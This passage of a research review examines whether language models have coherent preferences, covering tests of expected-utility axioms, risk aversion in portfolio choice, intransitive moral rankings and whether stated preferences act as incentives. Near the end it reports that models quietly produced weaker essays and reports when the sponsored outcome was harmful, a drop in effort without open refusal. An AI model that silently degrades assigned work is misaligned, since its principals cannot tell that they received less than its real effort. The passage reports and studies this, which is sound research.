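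| Transitivity | All three comparisons among three options | A cycle |
| Continuity | A sure $20, or a chance p of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100% | Switching more than once |
| Independence | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of each and otherwise $10 | A reversed preference |

Across several model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Prompting a model to act afraid or angry, or adding a pattern representing the emotion to its internal activations, made it satisfy the axioms somewhat less often.

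The questions on continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise the model's monetary gain. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow an instruction and do the arithmetic, but doesn't show that it has preferences of its own that satisfy the axioms. The questions in the table are also easy to pass, even for a median maximiser. It would take the $30 over the $20, and would still prefer the $30 version when each has a 67% chance, because the medians are still $30 and $20. In the continuity test it would switch once, when p passes 50%, although its preferences violate continuity. A harder test would be to ask a model to choose between bet 1 and nothing, with and without a one-third chance of losing $5, because adding that chance reverses a median maximiser's preference but not that of someone who maximises expected dollars.

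Another of their experiments is more informative, because the models had no instruction about what to maximise. They chose between a sure amount, from $10 to $100, and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of a larger prize. The gamble's average value ranged from 15% below the sure amount to 15% above. A median maximiser would refuse every gamble with less than a 50% chance of winning and accept every one with more. Qwen-3-4B, a small model that Tak and colleagues studied in detail, instead switched sharply to the gamble once its average value passed the sure amount. This is good evidence that the model maximised expected money, at least when the question stated the probabilities. When one option had an unknown chance of winning, it strongly preferred the option with a known 50% chance.

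The written reasoning raises a doubt about what such answers mean. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, a related model, Qwen-3-8B, reasoned that it was an AI, couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described only by average return and standard deviation. One question offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For models with public weights, the researchers used the model's internal score for each letter to measure how strongly it favoured an option, so they didn't have to repeat the question.

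The transitivity test used sets of three portfolios in which a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse in both cases. The model passed if its choice between the first and third matched that order. Pass rates were at or near 100%. The models also nearly always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and responded smoothly to gradual changes.

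The models did worse when Buchanan and Foster made changes that shouldn't matter. Moving a portfolio to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it. So could adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. The researchers measured the second effect by comparing the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other before and after adding the third. If the odds went from 2:1 to 4:1, the model scored 0.67 out of 1. Such a model still favours the same portfolio, so its ranking can stay the same while the strength of its preference changes. That change matters most when two options are nearly tied.

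This is a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, not of the independence axiom. None of Buchanan and Foster's six tests mixed two options with the same third lottery. A high transitivity score also can't show that a model maximises expected utility. A model that ranked portfolios by mean minus variance would have passed the tests of transitivity, smoothness and preferring higher returns with lower risk, even though that rule violates the independence axiom.

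Buchanan and Foster estimated how risk-averse each model was by assuming a form of expected utility in which a portfolio's utility is its average return minus β times the average of its squared return. A higher β means more aversion to risk. In the question above, a model with β above about 1.67 should take the safer portfolio. All twelve models were risk-averse, but by different amounts, so a customer's investments could depend on which company's model they used. The researchers also trained one open model to have a chosen β, and its choices closely matched the target. This supports the idea behind Dhoot and colleagues' training experiments that developers can set a model's attitude to risk, though the task here was narrower.

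### Random mistakes or several rankings?

A model that ranks its options consistently might still produce an occasional cycle through random mistakes. Chawla and colleagues tested whether such mistakes could explain the cycles they observed. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and in both orders.

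Suppose every item has a fixed score, and a model adds independent random noise to each score before comparing two items. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A should beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. This condition is stricter than transitivity, because a model can break it without having a cycle. For example, a model might choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time.

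Nearly every combination of model and task violated transitivity more than chance could explain. On questions with the same wording and order, every combination did. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time, like a committee whose members take turns to answer. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. For the runaway car, the estimated number of rankings was 1 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. (The method recovered up to four rankings reliably in artificial data, so the higher estimates are rough.)

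They see the mixtures as a sign that models reflect the differing values of the people who wrote their training data. That is plausible for jokes and moral dilemmas, but OLMo 3 7B also needed 4.9 rankings to compare the populations of US cities, which have only one correct order. Different values can't explain that, so at least some of the extra rankings probably reflect inconsistent ways of guessing.

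Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the committee idea more strictly in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety, so a full set contained 21 pairs. There were six sets of differing severity, each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of answers across the five models. They turned reasoning off and read each model's probability of giving either answer.

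In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers that a model gave at least half the time fitted a single ranking. The model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least 90% of the time in only eight sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets. Chance would produce far fewer single rankings, since someone who answered all 21 questions by tossing a coin would give consistent answers only about once in 416 attempts.

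But a model's choices within a set can be consistent because of the order in which the descriptions appear, which has nothing to do with morality. If the pairs always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always chose the first description would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and the ranking would reverse when the order was swapped. Swapping the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases, and it almost completely reversed one of Grok's rankings.

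Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. Fitting a mixture is a different requirement from fitting a single ranking by majority. A model that always chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but chooses X over Z only half the time, has a single majority ranking. No mixture can produce those choices, because every ranking in it would have to put X above Y and Y above Z, and therefore X above Z. A mixture can also fit a model that has a majority cycle, such as one that chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each 60% of the time.

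Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across wordings and orders, which may account for part of the disagreement. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, so the averages alone would have been misleading. Since Tak and colleagues found that reasoning makes choices more consistent, models that reason before answering might do better.

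### Preferences that don't act as incentives

All these studies asked models to choose between descriptions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined whether a model would also work harder for an outcome it had chosen. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries or adopting different government policies. They fitted a utility to each outcome and used the utilities to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. On average, 94.4% of the predictions were correct. (This is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' results, since a single ranking can predict most choices well and still leave some cycles unexplained.)

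The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt stated that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces without knowing which was which.

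| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The second rules out the possibility that the models were already writing as well as they could or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. The models may have treated the sponsor's offer as fiction, but then it is odd that they wrote worse when the outcome was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid supporting, so the worse writing may reflect learned caution more than the models' rankings.

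The coherence argument concerns agents that act to bring about the outcomes they prefer. The models in this experiment had preferences that fitted a utility function well, but they put no measurable extra effort into getting what they had said they preferred.
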